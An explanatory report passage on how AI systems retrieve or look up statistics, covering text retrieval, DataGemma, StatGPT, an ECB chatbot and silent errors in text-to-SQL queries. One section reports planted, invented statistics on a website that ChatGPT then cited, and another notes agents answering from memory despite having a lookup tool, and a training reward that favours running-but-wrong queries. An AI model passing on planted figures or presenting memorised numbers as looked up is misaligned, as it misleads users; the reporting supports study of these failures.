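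In the financial reports, results depended heavily on the table's schema. Querying did far worse than text retrieval when a model proposed the schema. That schema described one field only as "The capital expenditure of the company", without a unit, and the system stored both a million and a billion as 1. Any query on that column would treat the two values as equal, and the original wording would no longer be there to correct the error. The researchers' own schema, which took a few hours to prepare, avoided most of these problems. A statistical agency does this work before it publishes a database, and the work is a large part of the database's value.

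Luo and colleagues tested counting, ranking and finding extremes on a larger scale, with more than 13,000 questions about over 2,000 résumés. They scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer. The best existing retrieval method they tried scored 1.51. Their own system, which retrieves whole documents, filters out irrelevant ones and passes the counting and sorting to separate tools, scored 6.63. Both scores are so low that the improvement means little in practice. Word overlap is also a poor measure for numbers, because 41 scores no better than 400 when the answer is 42. No question needed more than 50 documents, and a total across 500 documents would be harder still.

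Many current chatbots can search several times, but they may still miss records. OpenAI's service could search repeatedly in the hotel test and still came last. Koshorek and colleagues think this was because the model couldn't detect when it had found everything. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that keeps retrieving and checking evidence until the results settle. The method doesn't need a schema, but it may stop finding new records before it has found them all. A database query, by contrast, has a definite end because the number of rows is known.

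### When the retrieved statistic is invented

All these comparisons used broadly reliable documents. On the open web, the passage that best matches a question may contain a made-up number.

In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how chatbots choose their sources, launched a site called StateGlobe, which he described in *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026). A script combined 300 topics in marketing and web technology with 200 countries and had an OpenAI model write a page with five "key statistics" for each pair. In *Publish stats, get cited* (2026), his account from October, he gives the page count as 50,000 and says he checked none of the figures. At five per page, that is about 250,000 figures.

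He put a notice on the home page telling human visitors that the site was an experiment, but hid it from crawlers such as OpenAI's, which collect web pages. The notice suggests that he wasn't trying to deceive people, though hiding it from the crawler sounds unfair to the chatbot.

Google listed almost the whole site within a week, then nearly stopped showing it after two updates to its search engine. ChatGPT kept opening the site's pages. Yesilyurt's October figures come from several tracking tools, and each figure supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

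| What the tools recorded | Tool | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| About 72,000 page openings by ChatGPT in 30 days | Cloudflare | ChatGPT used a figure from each page |
| Over 10,000 visits from ChatGPT since March | Google Analytics | Visitors believed or reused the figures |
| Links from more than 330 other websites | Ahrefs and Semrush | The people who linked to the site found it through ChatGPT |

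The 72,000 openings came from ChatGPT-User, the program ChatGPT uses to read a page while answering someone. Yesilyurt counts each one as an answer to a real question. But one question can lead to several openings, and the log doesn't record what ChatGPT wrote afterwards. The visits are better evidence that ChatGPT cited the site, because they normally mean someone clicked a link in an answer.

In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), a French version of his account, Yesilyurt reports also finding the invented figures in investment research by Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article and an Indian business publication. How they got there is less certain. The writers may have relied on ChatGPT, but they could also have found the site through Google in its first weeks, or through a page that had already cited it.

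Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, points out that outsiders can't check these measurements and that Yesilyurt's employer, Peec AI, earns money from companies that want to appear in chatbots' answers. The experiment also tracked only ChatGPT in detail. Still, the change in the result is hard to dismiss. In a three-hour sample in March, ChatGPT-User made one request, and the marketing newsletter Growth Memo concluded that OpenAI's crawler "crawls everything - and cites almost nothing". By October, ChatGPT-User was opening about 2,400 pages a day.

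According to lilyraynyc in *The AI Slop Loop*, a BBC journalist falsely claimed on his little-visited personal site that he was the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim in their answers.

Checking an answer against its source can't catch a number that was fabricated in the source. If ChatGPT accurately copies a number from StateGlobe, the source supports it, even though another model fabricated the number when it wrote the page from memory. Yesilyurt calls what follows "citation laundering", because the number looks more reliable each time someone cites it.

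Asking several chatbots doesn't help much either, because assistants that draw on the same websites don't confirm a figure independently. In *Zombie Stats*, Grenfell (2026) put 200 questions to five AI assistants and tried to trace 1,285 of the statistics they cited to their origin. Fewer than half led to a study that gave the same figure. All five assistants repeated the claim that 44 percent of salespeople give up after one follow-up attempt, but Grenfell couldn't find a study behind it. An untraceable figure isn't necessarily false, and Grenfell's company, Trakkr, sells tools for tracking AI answers.

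Storing figures in a database does not make them accurate. StateGlobe kept its pages in an SQL database, and a query would have returned its invented figures exactly. The Philippine Statistics Authority's database is more reliable because the authority is responsible for what goes into it. A retrieval system can gain some of this reliability by searching only a list of trusted sources, as Cornelißen suggests to developers, but it then loses access to much of the web.

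### What text provides that a database may not

Much of the information on the web is not in any database. A city council may publish the cost of a bridge only in the minutes of a meeting, and a company may give the number of workers at one factory only in its annual report. Text retrieval can find such figures when a document states them explicitly, so nobody has to predict which ones will be needed and put them in a table.

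Text can also explain the numbers it contains. A news report on the Philippine economy can say that growth of 5.6 percent is a first estimate, excludes inflation and missed the government's target. A query that returns only the value column gives none of this. But the OECD warns that reference periods, revision footnotes and notes on method can disappear when an AI system summarises a source, so the explanation may not reach the user.

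The two methods can also work together. Koshorek and colleagues tested a system that uses a query to narrow the collection to relevant documents, then retrieves passages from them. It correctly answered 70.2 percent of all 150 questions about financial reports, most of which concern a single document, compared with 67.7 percent for text retrieval alone. The difference is about four questions, which is weak evidence that combining the methods helps. Google's DataGemma combines them the other way round, by retrieving tables from a statistical database for a model to read.

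## Looking a number up in a public statistical database

A model that uses a statistical database has to describe the number it needs precisely enough for a program to fetch it, rather than remember the number or pick it out of a passage. This is easy when someone asks for the population of France, but much harder when they ask about "debt" or "inflation", because a large database may hold dozens of series that fit the word.

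### From a question to a lookup

The table shows, step by step, how a system with access to the World Bank's data would answer the question "How fast did the Philippine economy grow in 2024?"

| Step | Intended result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Decide to look the number up | The system prepares a request | The model answers 5.6 from memory |
| Identify the indicator, place and period | Real GDP growth, the Philippines, 2024 | The model takes "grew" to mean nominal growth |
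| Find the database's identifiers for them | The code for real GDP growth, PHL, 2024 | The search picks a similar series, such as growth per person |
| Call the service | The service returns 5.7 | The service has no value for that year |
| Give the value and its source | "5.7 percent (World Bank, January 2026)" | The answer leaves out the date of the data |

Calling the service is the simplest step. Statistical agencies offer APIs, interfaces that let one program request data from another. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) gives an example from Statistics Netherlands, whose table of births in the Caribbean Netherlands has the identifier 85332ENG. A program gets the table by putting that identifier into a standard web address, so a language model needs only the identifier to request the table.

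Places and periods are usually manageable too, because countries have standard codes and "last year" has only one meaning on a given day. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the indicator. In *From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024), a set of slides, a language model turns a question about sulphur emissions in Australia in 2013 into coded fields. It selects AUS for the country, 2013 for the year and SOX (sulphur oxides) for the pollutant, although the search text refers to sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide is the main sulphur oxide, so the two figures should be close, but the indicators are different.

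To find an indicator, a system can compare the question with written descriptions of the available series, much as text retrieval compares it with passages. This method can pick the wrong series when the descriptions are nearly identical, as they are for gross debt and net debt.

### DataGemma's two designs

Google's DataGemma models, released in September 2024, were an early attempt to connect a language model to a very large collection of statistics. The models are old now, but the study behind them, *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is still useful because it measured several steps of the lookup separately.

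The collection is Data Commons, an open-source Google project that gathers public statistics from the United Nations, census bureaus, health ministries and other bodies and converts them to a common vocabulary. In 2024 it held more than 250 billion data points, but its coverage was very uneven. It had over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States as a whole and over 100,000 for US counties, with far fewer for other rich countries and fewer still for the rest of the world.

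Radhakrishnan and colleagues built two systems. In the *interleaved* design, a model writes its answer and adds a query beside each statistic. Given the question about Philippine growth, it might write "6 percent" followed by a query for the Philippines' real GDP growth in 2024. Software sends the query to Data Commons, removes it from the text and shows the database's value, with its source, next to the model's own.

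To teach a model to do this, the researchers collected about 400 answers containing statistics. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, insert a query beside each number, then corrected the queries that didn't follow the instructions. They trained two versions of Gemma, Google's open model, on the results. The versions had 7 billion and 27 billion *parameters*, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

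The models write their queries in plain English. Training a model to know the identifiers of Data Commons' millions of variables and relations would be expensive and would probably make it worse at other things. Rephrasing the sentence around a number as a question is much easier. Separate software then splits the question into parts. It finds the variable by similarity search, the place by matching names, and words such as "highest" or "change" with hand-written patterns. It fits these parts into one of a small set of templates, such as "How many XX in YY", and calls the Data Commons API.

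In the *tables-first* design, a trained model turns the user's question into several simple ones, such as the life expectancy in each country, and Data Commons returns a table for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the original question and the tables and writes the answer. Gemini's input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, because a comparison can bring in tables for all 50 US states or 194 countries over many years.

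The researchers also tried listing every Data Commons variable in the prompt, so that the model would query only data that existed. This worked much worse. A question about the "healthiest countries" matches many variables, and the model was bad at choosing among them.

The interleaved model doesn't have to identify in advance that a question needs data, because writing a number triggers the query. That helps when someone asks for a general essay on the Philippine economy and the statistics come up along the way. But the lookup can't change the argument around the number. If the model writes that growth "slowed to 5 percent" and the database returns 5.7, up from 5.5 the year before, the word "slowed" remains wrong. A tables-first model can avoid this mistake because it has the figures before it starts writing.

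### The interleaved design's results

The researchers wrote 101 test questions, 96 of them about public statistics. Some asked for one figure, such as the number of US households with someone over 65. Others, 22 in all, were much more complex, such as which of the counties with a median age over 40 have the highest asthma rates. The other five questions tested whether the models could still do ordinary tasks such as writing a haiku.

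Graders checked every statistic for which Data Commons returned a value. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write in one place that their own team did most of the grading, and in another that the graders of this design were neither authors nor direct team members. The table below, calculated from their percentages, shows how often each number was right.

| Outcome | Smaller model (366 statistics) | Larger model (114 statistics) |
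|---|---|---|
| Database right, model wrong | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Both right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Model right, database wrong | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database was therefore right for about 58 percent of statistics with either model, while the models' own numbers were right for about 5 and 17 percent. The rows leave out about 7 percent of statistics, perhaps because the graders excluded cases where the model's query was irrelevant, which made up about the same share.

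When only one of the two numbers was right, the database's was right about 20 times as often as the smaller model's and 7 times as often as the larger model's. A reader who saw two different figures would therefore have done better to choose the database's. But in roughly three cases out of ten both numbers were wrong, so the reader would have had a wrong number even from a reputable source.

Most of the wrong database values came from the step that matches a question to a data series. Data Commons returned a related but incorrect result for 26.5 percent of the smaller model's statistics and 21.1 percent of the larger model's, often because it had no data for the closest match. If someone asks for the number of nurses in a town and the database has only the number of health workers in the county, a system that always returns its best match will give the county figure, when a blank would be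 more useful.

Many queries returned nothing. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that Data Commons answered only about 23 to 24 percent of the models' queries, but their own counts give higher rates. The smaller model got 366 statistics from 793 queries (46 percent), and the larger got 114 from 407 (28 percent). The reported rate also implies that about three quarters of queries went unanswered, but the reasons they list for missing answers cover only 41 percent of the smaller model's queries and 60 percent of the larger's.

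By the counts, about 27 percent of the smaller model's queries and 16 percent of the larger model's ended in a correct database value. The most common reason a query returned no value was that Data Commons didn't have the dataset, which a better language model wouldn't have fixed. This happened in 30 percent of all queries for the smaller model and 37 percent for the larger one.

### Why 58 percent and 99 percent measure different things

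Graders checked the numbers in the tables-first design's answers against the tables that the system had fetched, and about 99 percent were correct, out of roughly 200 for each version of the trained model. The design appears far more accurate, but this figure mainly measures how well Gemini copied from a table.

If the system wrongly fetched nominal growth for the Philippines and Gemini wrote "8.7 percent", the number would match the table and count as correct. In the interleaved test, graders checked whether the database's value was right for the user's question, so they would have marked the same 8.7 as wrong if the question was about real growth. Choosing the wrong series therefore lowers the 58 percent figure but not the 99 percent one. Both designs used the same software to turn questions into lookups, so the tables-first system presumably fetched some wrong tables too.

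Radhakrishnan and colleagues also report that only 39 percent of statistics were accurate when Gemini answered without tables. That figure is based on 28 statistics. The graders had no fetched table to compare them with and must have checked them some other way, so part of the gap between 39 and 99 percent may come from the different method of checking.

Gemini was less reliable when it drew conclusions from the numbers. With the smaller trained model, 72 percent of its inferences were right, and with the larger, 76 percent. Some were plainly wrong, such as a list of the top five countries that left one out. Others went beyond the data, such as taking a median age of 35 as evidence of many young professionals and families. With the smaller model, 18 inferences went beyond the data and 5 were wrong, while with the larger, 5 went beyond the data and 24 were wrong. Gemini wrote the answers in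 both cases, so the reversal probably has less to do with its ability to reason than with which tables it received or how graders distinguished the two kinds of error.

The design's *coverage*, the share of questions for which it returned any grounded number, was also low, at 24 of the 101 questions with the smaller model and 29 with the larger. When it returned none, the trained model had usually written a poor query or Data Commons lacked the dataset. In about a tenth of these cases, Gemini received the tables but didn't use them.

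Many of the study's example questions are about American places, for which Data Commons had the most data. Coverage might have been even lower for questions about other countries.

### Data Commons as a tool for any agent

DataGemma needed specially trained models, but current models can use tools they weren't trained on if given a description of what each tool does and what input it takes. An *agent* is a model that calls tools and reads the results until it has finished a task.

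In September 2025, Google released a Data Commons server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. According to Campus Technology's *Google Makes Public Datasets More Accessible* (2025), agents can use the server without dealing with the underlying APIs. It supports requests ranging from a broad search for a region's health data to comparisons of several variables and full reports. One early user was the ONE Data Agent, which Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* presents as a way to compile figures that people would otherwise pull from several datasets by hand.

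At first, users had to install and run the server themselves. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) explains that this ruled the server out in high-security settings and made it hard to offer an agent to many people. Google has hosted the server since February 2026, and Data Commons (2026) describes the service as free.

DataGemma's percentages don't carry over to these agents. A current model can write a better query than a small model from 2024, and it can reword a search that fails. It still can't retrieve a dataset that Data Commons doesn't have. More freedom to search may even add errors, because an agent that finds no figure for a town may use the county's instead, though a careful one would tell the user.

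In *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah (2026) tested eight models on 400 questions about World Bank data, such as which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. The models had to find the identifiers themselves, using tools to search indicator names, look up codes, retrieve values and do arithmetic. Accuracy ranged from 28 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 86 percent for Qwen 3 32B, an open model less than half Llama's size. Scores varied somewhat with the number of tool-use examples in the prompt.

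Ferguson and colleagues saw no invented data values, because the models always tried to retrieve the data. The models did invent codes for indicators and countries, and this was the main reason for Llama's poor result. An invented code is a much safer mistake than an invented growth rate, because the tool rejects a code that doesn't exist and returns an error message, and the model can then search for the real one. In its basic test without examples, Qwen 3 32B made at least one failed call on 34 percent of questions but still answered 84 percent of all questions correctly.

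An error message can't help when the model chooses a real code for the wrong indicator, and that mistake was less likely in this test than in ordinary use. The researchers removed indicators expressed as a share of something else, such as farmland as a percentage of a country's land, to avoid ambiguity. They also tested only questions for which the database had every value. The models were fairly small, so today's leading models would probably score higher on the same questions.

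### StatGPT and the exact figure "every time"

The IMF's StatGPT sends its queries to official statistical services. The software company EPAM developed it with the IMF and has published the code. Like Data Commons, StatGPT offers an MCP server, which lets outside agents use its tools, according to EPAM's *StatGPT Backend* (2025).

StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide to the code for AI coding assistants, lists the steps of a data request. The system first tidies the question, then extracts the countries and periods. It searches for indicators by keyword and by similarity, uses a language model to help choose among the results, and picks a dataset. It then checks that the data exist before running the query in SDMX, a format that statistical agencies share.

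Tebrake and colleagues promise the exact published figure "every time", and a slide by Tebrake makes the stronger claim of "No hallucinations". They are right as far as invented values go, because an outage or a bad code produces an error instead of a number.

An exact figure from the wrong series can be further off than an invented one. In Tebrake's example, a chatbot gave a false debt figure of 117.1. The real figures for gross and net debt are about 26 points apart, so a user who wanted one and got the other would be further from the right answer than with the chatbot's figure.

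Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable warn in Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* that poor descriptions of data can lead even a well-designed system to the wrong series, unit or period. For instance, a system may take "inflation" to mean whichever indicator is easiest to find.

StatGPT's main defence is to ask the user to clarify the request. In an example from its *GTDC Portal User Guide*, a user requests Japan's government debt for 2023. StatGPT offers two datasets, one on government debt from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* and one on "portfolio investment in government debt securities", and recommends the *Outlook* for a general overview. The user picks the investment data, and StatGPT then asks in which countries Japan holds these investments.

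That last question suggests that the second dataset covers what other governments owe to investors in Japan, which is nearly the opposite of what the user asked for. The short description doesn't make this clear, and the user in the example chooses that dataset. Neither option mentions gross or net debt. Asking the user is still better than choosing a dataset silently, but it only works if the user can understand the options.

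StatGPT's check for available data deals more directly with the problem that hurt DataGemma. If the requested series has no value for 2023, the system can detect this before it answers. It could then tell the user or move on to a similar series, and that choice matters as much as the check. The agent can also search the web and IMF publications, but those answers carry the usual risks of text retrieval, so the promise of exact figures covers only answers from a data query.

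Accuracy measurements are harder to find than descriptions of the design. More than 100 people from international organisations and national statistical agencies evaluated StatGPT 2.0 on eight datasets. *EPAM Unveils StatGPT 2.0 Platform with IMF, Enhancing Global Data Accessibility* (BigDATAwire, 2024) mentions positive feedback but does not give the share of answers that were correct. The most useful figures come from a similar system at the European Central Bank (ECB).

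### Measured accuracy at the European Central Bank

*Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB data portal* (Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot for the European Central Bank's public data. Its running example is a question about inflation in Germany and Italy "last year". One language model rewrites the question to specify the inflation rate in 2024, and another splits it into one question per country. A similarity search then finds the series, including the German one, whose key is ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR. The chatbot inserts the keys and dates into a fixed SQL query, so the model has very little to write.

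The M in the key stands for monthly, and the query covers January to December 2024, so it returns twelve inflation rates for each country. All 24 numbers are exact, but a user who wanted one figure for the year would still need the annual average.

The bank's experts based 525 questions on search logs and requests to its hotline, and wrote a reference answer to each. About 80 of the questions were off-topic, and the table gives the results for the rest.

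| What the system found | Among the first five results | As the first result |
|---|---|---|
| The right dataset | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| The right series | 79.2% | 55.3% |
| The right values | 79.2% | 55.3% |

The last two rows are identical because the chatbot always got the dates right once it had the right series. Nearly all the difficulty was in finding the series. The chatbot returned the exact figures whenever it found the right series, but it ranked that series first for just over half of the questions, so an ECB version of the IMF's promise would hold only in part.

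The chatbot may be a little better than the 55 percent suggests. The test accepted only the series the experts had chosen, and a loosely worded question can fit more than one. The chatbot also lists up to five other series, so a knowledgeable user can correct its choice. A longer list wouldn't help much more, because for roughly 90 questions the right series wasn't among the first 100 results.

The right series was among the first five results for 88 percent of requests for a particular value, compared with 57.5 percent of requests asking where to find data. Requests for a value probably name the indicator, place and period more clearly.

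The prototype searched about 300,000 series, a tenth of those on the bank's portal. A search over all of them would have to separate more near-duplicates. But the team got better results when a language model reordered the top ten series, so a model stronger than GPT-4o, which the chatbot used, might well rank the right one first more often. The team is also considering a chatbot that fills in the query field by field with the user.

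People who have only an ordinary chatbot can do something similar by hand. According to Conversable Economist, Tebrake and colleagues suggest that users write a series of prompts, starting with the general subject, then settling on a dataset, and only then asking for particular figures. This gives users a chance to notice a wrong dataset before any number appears.

### Agents that have the tool and don't use it

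None of this helps if the agent never looks the number up. An agent connected to Data Commons can still answer a question about Philippine growth from memory, and the user may assume the figure came from the database.

Research on tool use in general has more often found the opposite problem, which is unnecessary tool calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents tend to call tools indiscriminately, even for questions they could answer directly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state just before it began its answer, and the classifier could predict whether the model needed a tool. The internal state therefore contained information about whether a tool was needed, but the model didn't use it reliably.

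Ferguson and colleagues also saw models skip tools, despite instructions to use one whenever it was available for the task. The models always tried to retrieve the data, but some then did basic arithmetic themselves instead of calling the calculator tools. A model that usually writes sums as text may not call a tool for them. The same could happen with a familiar statistic, especially in the middle of a longer piece of writing.

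For statistics, an unnecessary lookup takes a few seconds and a little money, while a skipped lookup can put an unsupported number in the answer. A model's ability to answer is also a poor guide to whether it should look the number up. For example, a model that learned the first-release figure for Philippine growth can answer confidently, but it would find the revised figure only by looking it up.

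A developer can force the model to look a number up instead of letting it decide whether to. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares giving the model no tool, letting it decide whether to call the tool, and having the software force the call. A forced call prevents the model from skipping the lookup, but the model still writes the input and can search for the wrong thing.

Requiring a lookup for every message would be too strict, because some questions have no answer in the database. The ECB's chatbot should have declined about 80 off-topic questions, including requests for opinions and for nonexistent datasets, but it responded to 31 of them with data. A better rule would require a lookup only when the answer will contain a statistic, which is close to what DataGemma's interleaved design does.

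Software can also catch a skipped lookup afterwards. An agent's log records each tool call, so a program can flag any answer that gives a statistic without an earlier data query. This check would not flag cases like DataGemma's unused tables, where the system queried for data and received it, but its answer contained no figures from the tables.

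## Translating a question into SQL, silent errors and safeguards

The European Central Bank's chatbot only inserts series keys and dates into a fixed query. That is enough when a stored value answers the question, but many questions need a total across several tables, a ratio or a ranking. In a text-to-SQL system, the model writes the whole query, so it can answer far more questions but can also make mistakes that a fixed query prevents. The hardest to catch are *silent errors*, where a query runs without an error message and returns a plausible number that answers a different question.

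### From question to query

*Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) follows an agent as it answers the question "How many superheroes have blue eyes?"

The agent starts by choosing tables and columns. It lists the tables in the database, picks "superhero" and "colour", and reads their schemas. The eye_colour_id column in the superhero table holds codes instead of colour names. The names are in the colour table, so the query needs both.

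Translating a question into SQL is harder in company databases, which can have more than a thousand columns. A model that hasn't seen the right part of the schema may invent a table or column name. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a system that makes the model look up tables and columns and commit to a list of them before it writes a query. Invented names caused 26.4 percent of failures in a basic version of the system and 2.8 percent in the version with this requirement.

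The agent also has to match the user's words to stored values. The colour table contains 'Blue', and in many databases a filter for 'blue' would match nothing. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a query about playing cards that looked for 'legal' in a column that contains 'Legal'. Some systems keep a searchable index of stored values so that the model can see the exact spelling before writing the query.

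The agent then writes a query equivalent to this one:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM colour
JOIN superhero ON superhero.eye_colour_id = colour.id
WHERE colour.colour = 'Blue';
```

A model checks the query's syntax, then the database runs it and returns 234. This agent stops after one run because repeated queries on very large databases take a lot of computing power.

Other systems write several queries and choose among them. Agentar-Scale-SQL had the best published test result that Dave and colleagues found on the BIRD benchmark. It uses one model trained to reason its way to a query and another that works from similar questions that already have answers. The system runs each candidate query in an isolated environment and uses error messages and summaries of the results to repair it, for a limited number of rounds. It then groups the candidates that return the same result, and a trained model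 compares them in a kind of tournament.

Simpler systems choose the most common result across several attempts. This fails if most attempts misread the question in the same way.

### Why repair misses silent errors

A repair loop needs a signal that the query is wrong. *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes syntax errors, which the database rejects, from semantic errors, where the query runs but returns the wrong data. Detecting a semantic error requires a known correct answer or a person to check the result.

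Suppose the superhero table also had a hair_colour_id column and the model used that instead. The query would return the number of superheroes with blue hair. Because both columns exist and the join is valid, the database would not raise an error.

Shen and colleagues tested five repair methods on 690 wrong queries that the system MAC-SQL had written with GPT-3.5 for BIRD. The most cautious method had the model rewrite a query only if it crashed, returned nothing or returned missing values. Errors in syntax or in table and column names, most of which stop a query from running, fell from 96 to 29. Semantic errors fell only from 304 to 275.

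The other four methods had the model rewrite every query. They fixed 137 to 161 queries, compared with 75 for the cautious method, but broke 47 to 55 correct ones, compared with four. In one case, the original query correctly looked for members in the state of Maryland, but the database also had a city called Maryland, and the model changed the query to filter by that city instead.

An empty result can reveal a semantic error, but many wrong queries return something. A count that matches no rows returns 0, which is a valid number. *SQLens* (2025) describes a query that returned 0 when the correct answer was 26. Even an invented column name doesn't always cause an error. SQLite, a widely used database program, treats a quoted name that matches no column as ordinary text and runs the query anyway.

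Better models make fewer errors of both kinds, but they eliminate a larger share of the crashes. When Shen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in MAC-SQL, syntax and naming errors on BIRD fell from 96 to 17, while semantic errors fell from 304 to 156. The figures in *Reward Blindness* (2026) show the same pattern across four systems that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of wrong queries with semantic errors was 84 percent in the least accurate system and 99 percent (490 of 497) in the most accurate. Users of a good system will therefore rarely see an error message, and its absence is little evidence that the answer is right.

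Training may add to the problem of silent errors. Dave and colleagues describe a model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, that earned 1 point in training for a correct result, 0.1 for a query that ran but returned the wrong result, and 0 for a query that failed to run. The 0.1 encourages the model to write valid SQL, but it also means that a silent error scores slightly higher than a failed query.

### Hospital beds counted more than once

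Suppose a region has two hospitals, Northside with 200 beds and Southside with 100. A second table lists their wards, three at Northside and one at Southside. A user asks how many beds and how many wards the hospitals have, and the model writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(h.beds), COUNT(w.ward_id)
FROM hospitals h
JOIN wards w ON w.hospital_id = h.hospital_id;
```

The query returns 700 beds and 4 wards. The number of wards is right, but there are only 300 beds. The join produces one row per ward and repeats the hospital's beds on each row:

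| Hospital | Beds | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | 200 | Surgery |
| Northside | 200 | Maternity |
| Northside | 200 | Children |
| Southside | 100 | Surgery |

The sum counts Northside's 200 beds three times. An average would also be wrong, at 175 beds per hospital instead of 150, and that error would be harder to notice.

*Grain Theory* (2026) calls this a *fan trap* and recommends bringing each table to the right level of detail before joining. Here, that means counting the wards for each hospital first:

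```sql
SELECT SUM(h.beds), SUM(w.ward_count)
FROM hospitals h
LEFT JOIN (
  SELECT hospital_id, COUNT(*) AS ward_count
  FROM wards
  GROUP BY hospital_id
) w ON w.hospital_id = h.hospital_id;
```

The inner query returns one row per hospital, so the join no longer repeats any beds, and the answer is 300 beds and 4 wards. LEFT JOIN keeps a hospital that has no wards on record, which an ordinary join would drop.

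SUM(DISTINCT h.beds) adds each different value once, so it undercounts when hospitals have the same number of beds. Replacing SUM(h.beds) with it in the original query gives the correct total of 300 only because the two hospitals here are different sizes. If both had 200 beds, it would return 200 instead of 400. A test on this small database would pass, and the error would appear later with other data.

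Software can detect a fan trap from what one row represents in each table and in the joined result, without looking at the data. If each row in the result represents a ward and the query sums a column that describes hospitals, the total may count some hospitals more than once.

### An average of two unemployment rates

Here is a table of two regions that together make up a country:

| region | labour_force | unemployment_rate |
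|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 4.0 |
| B | 100,000 | 10.0 |

A user asks for the country's unemployment rate. The obvious query averages the column:

```sql
SELECT AVG(unemployment_rate)
FROM regions;
```

It returns 7.0 percent. But region A has 36,000 unemployed people and region B has 10,000, which makes 46,000 out of a labour force of a million, or 4.6 percent. The simple average gives both regions equal weight even though A is nine times as large. The correct query weights each rate by the labour force:

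```sql
SELECT SUM(unemployment_rate * labour_force)
       / SUM(labour_force)
FROM regions;
```

This returns 4.6. Weighting by total population instead would usually give a different figure, because the unemployment rate is a share of people who are working or looking for work.

Even the correct query gives the wrong result if a value is missing. Suppose region B hasn't reported its rate. SQL leaves B out of the numerator but still counts its labour force in the denominator, so the result is 3.6 percent, lower than the rate in either region. Leaving B out of both gives 4.0 percent, which is right for region A but not for the country. The system would have to tell the user that a region is missing.

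Division can also go wrong because SQLite discards the fraction when it divides one whole number by another, so 46,000 divided by 1,000,000 is 0. Shen and colleagues found a query that returned 1 instead of 1.416 for this reason, an error much easier to believe than a result of 0.

### Kinds of silent error and how often they occur

Shen and colleagues spent about 840 person-hours sorting 4,602 wrong queries into 27 types of error. Their study is the most detailed count among those discussed here, although it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The queries for the BIRD benchmark contained 2,620 errors, excluding cases where the benchmark itself was wrong. The table matches six kinds of silent error to the closest types in the study.

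| Silent error | Example | Errors on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column or table | Nominal growth instead of real growth | 383 wrong output columns, 212 wrong tables |
| Dropped or wrong filter | A total that includes closed hospitals | 205 |
| Duplicated rows | 700 beds instead of 300 | 71 |
| Missing values | 3.6 percent unemployment with region B missing | 13 |
| Wrong period | A financial year instead of a calendar year | No separate count |
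| Wrong denominator | 7 percent unemployment instead of 4.6 | Part of the 383 wrong output columns |

The match is approximate. The 71 errors were in queries that counted the wrong thing or failed to remove duplicates, and the 13 were in queries that sorted a column without excluding missing values. Another 920 errors, about a third of the total, were in queries so wrong that the researchers could not tell which change would correct them.

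Wrong output columns were the most common identifiable type of error. These queries often used the wrong numerator or denominator, which matters particularly for statistics because many are rates, shares or averages.

Newer studies also find that most errors arise in linking the question to the data. *UniQL* (2026) compares different versions of SQL and finds that, in most of them, the most common errors involve filters and values or tables and columns. *PV-SQL* (2026) used a language model to sort the failures of six models on BIRD, and its labels agreed with human reviewers in 88 of 100 cases. It attributed 33.9 percent of the failures to mistakes in assembling the query, and misunderstandings of the question or the database were another major cause.

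Wrong queries often contain more than one error. Eizaguirre and colleagues ran ten questions 50 times each on 11 models and found 1,730 errors in 930 wrong queries, nearly two per query. Fixing one error would often leave the answer wrong. Ten questions are too few to show which errors are common in general, but the models were much newer than those Shen and colleagues studied.

These frequencies depend on what the test counts as correct. A benchmark question usually states the filters it needs, but people at work often leave them out because their colleagues already know them. An accountant who asks for "revenue" may expect the total to exclude cancelled orders, but a model without that instruction will include them every time.

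In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) found several such errors when they tested models on a retailer's database. One table recorded the stock in each shop every day, and models often added up all the days, which made the stock roughly a thousand times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the last quarter before today, although the data ended in 2009. That query returned nothing, which the user would notice, but with current data the same kind of mistake could return a believable number for the wrong three months.

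### Fixing a measure's meaning in advance

An organisation can write down how to calculate each of its measures before anyone asks about them. An approved definition of the unemployment rate might look like this:

```yaml
unemployment_rate:
  expression: SUM(unemployment_rate * labour_force) / SUM(labour_force)
  level: region
  missing_values: report which regions are missing
```

With this definition, the model doesn't have to decide how to combine regions. A *semantic layer* is a collection of such definitions, together with the permitted joins and filters.

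The easiest way to use one is to give it to the model as text. Rumiantsau and Fokeev tested three models on 99 questions about the retailer. The models answered 46 to 51 percent correctly with only the schema, and 68 to 69 percent with a short document of definitions and conventions. The choice of model made no significant difference in either case.

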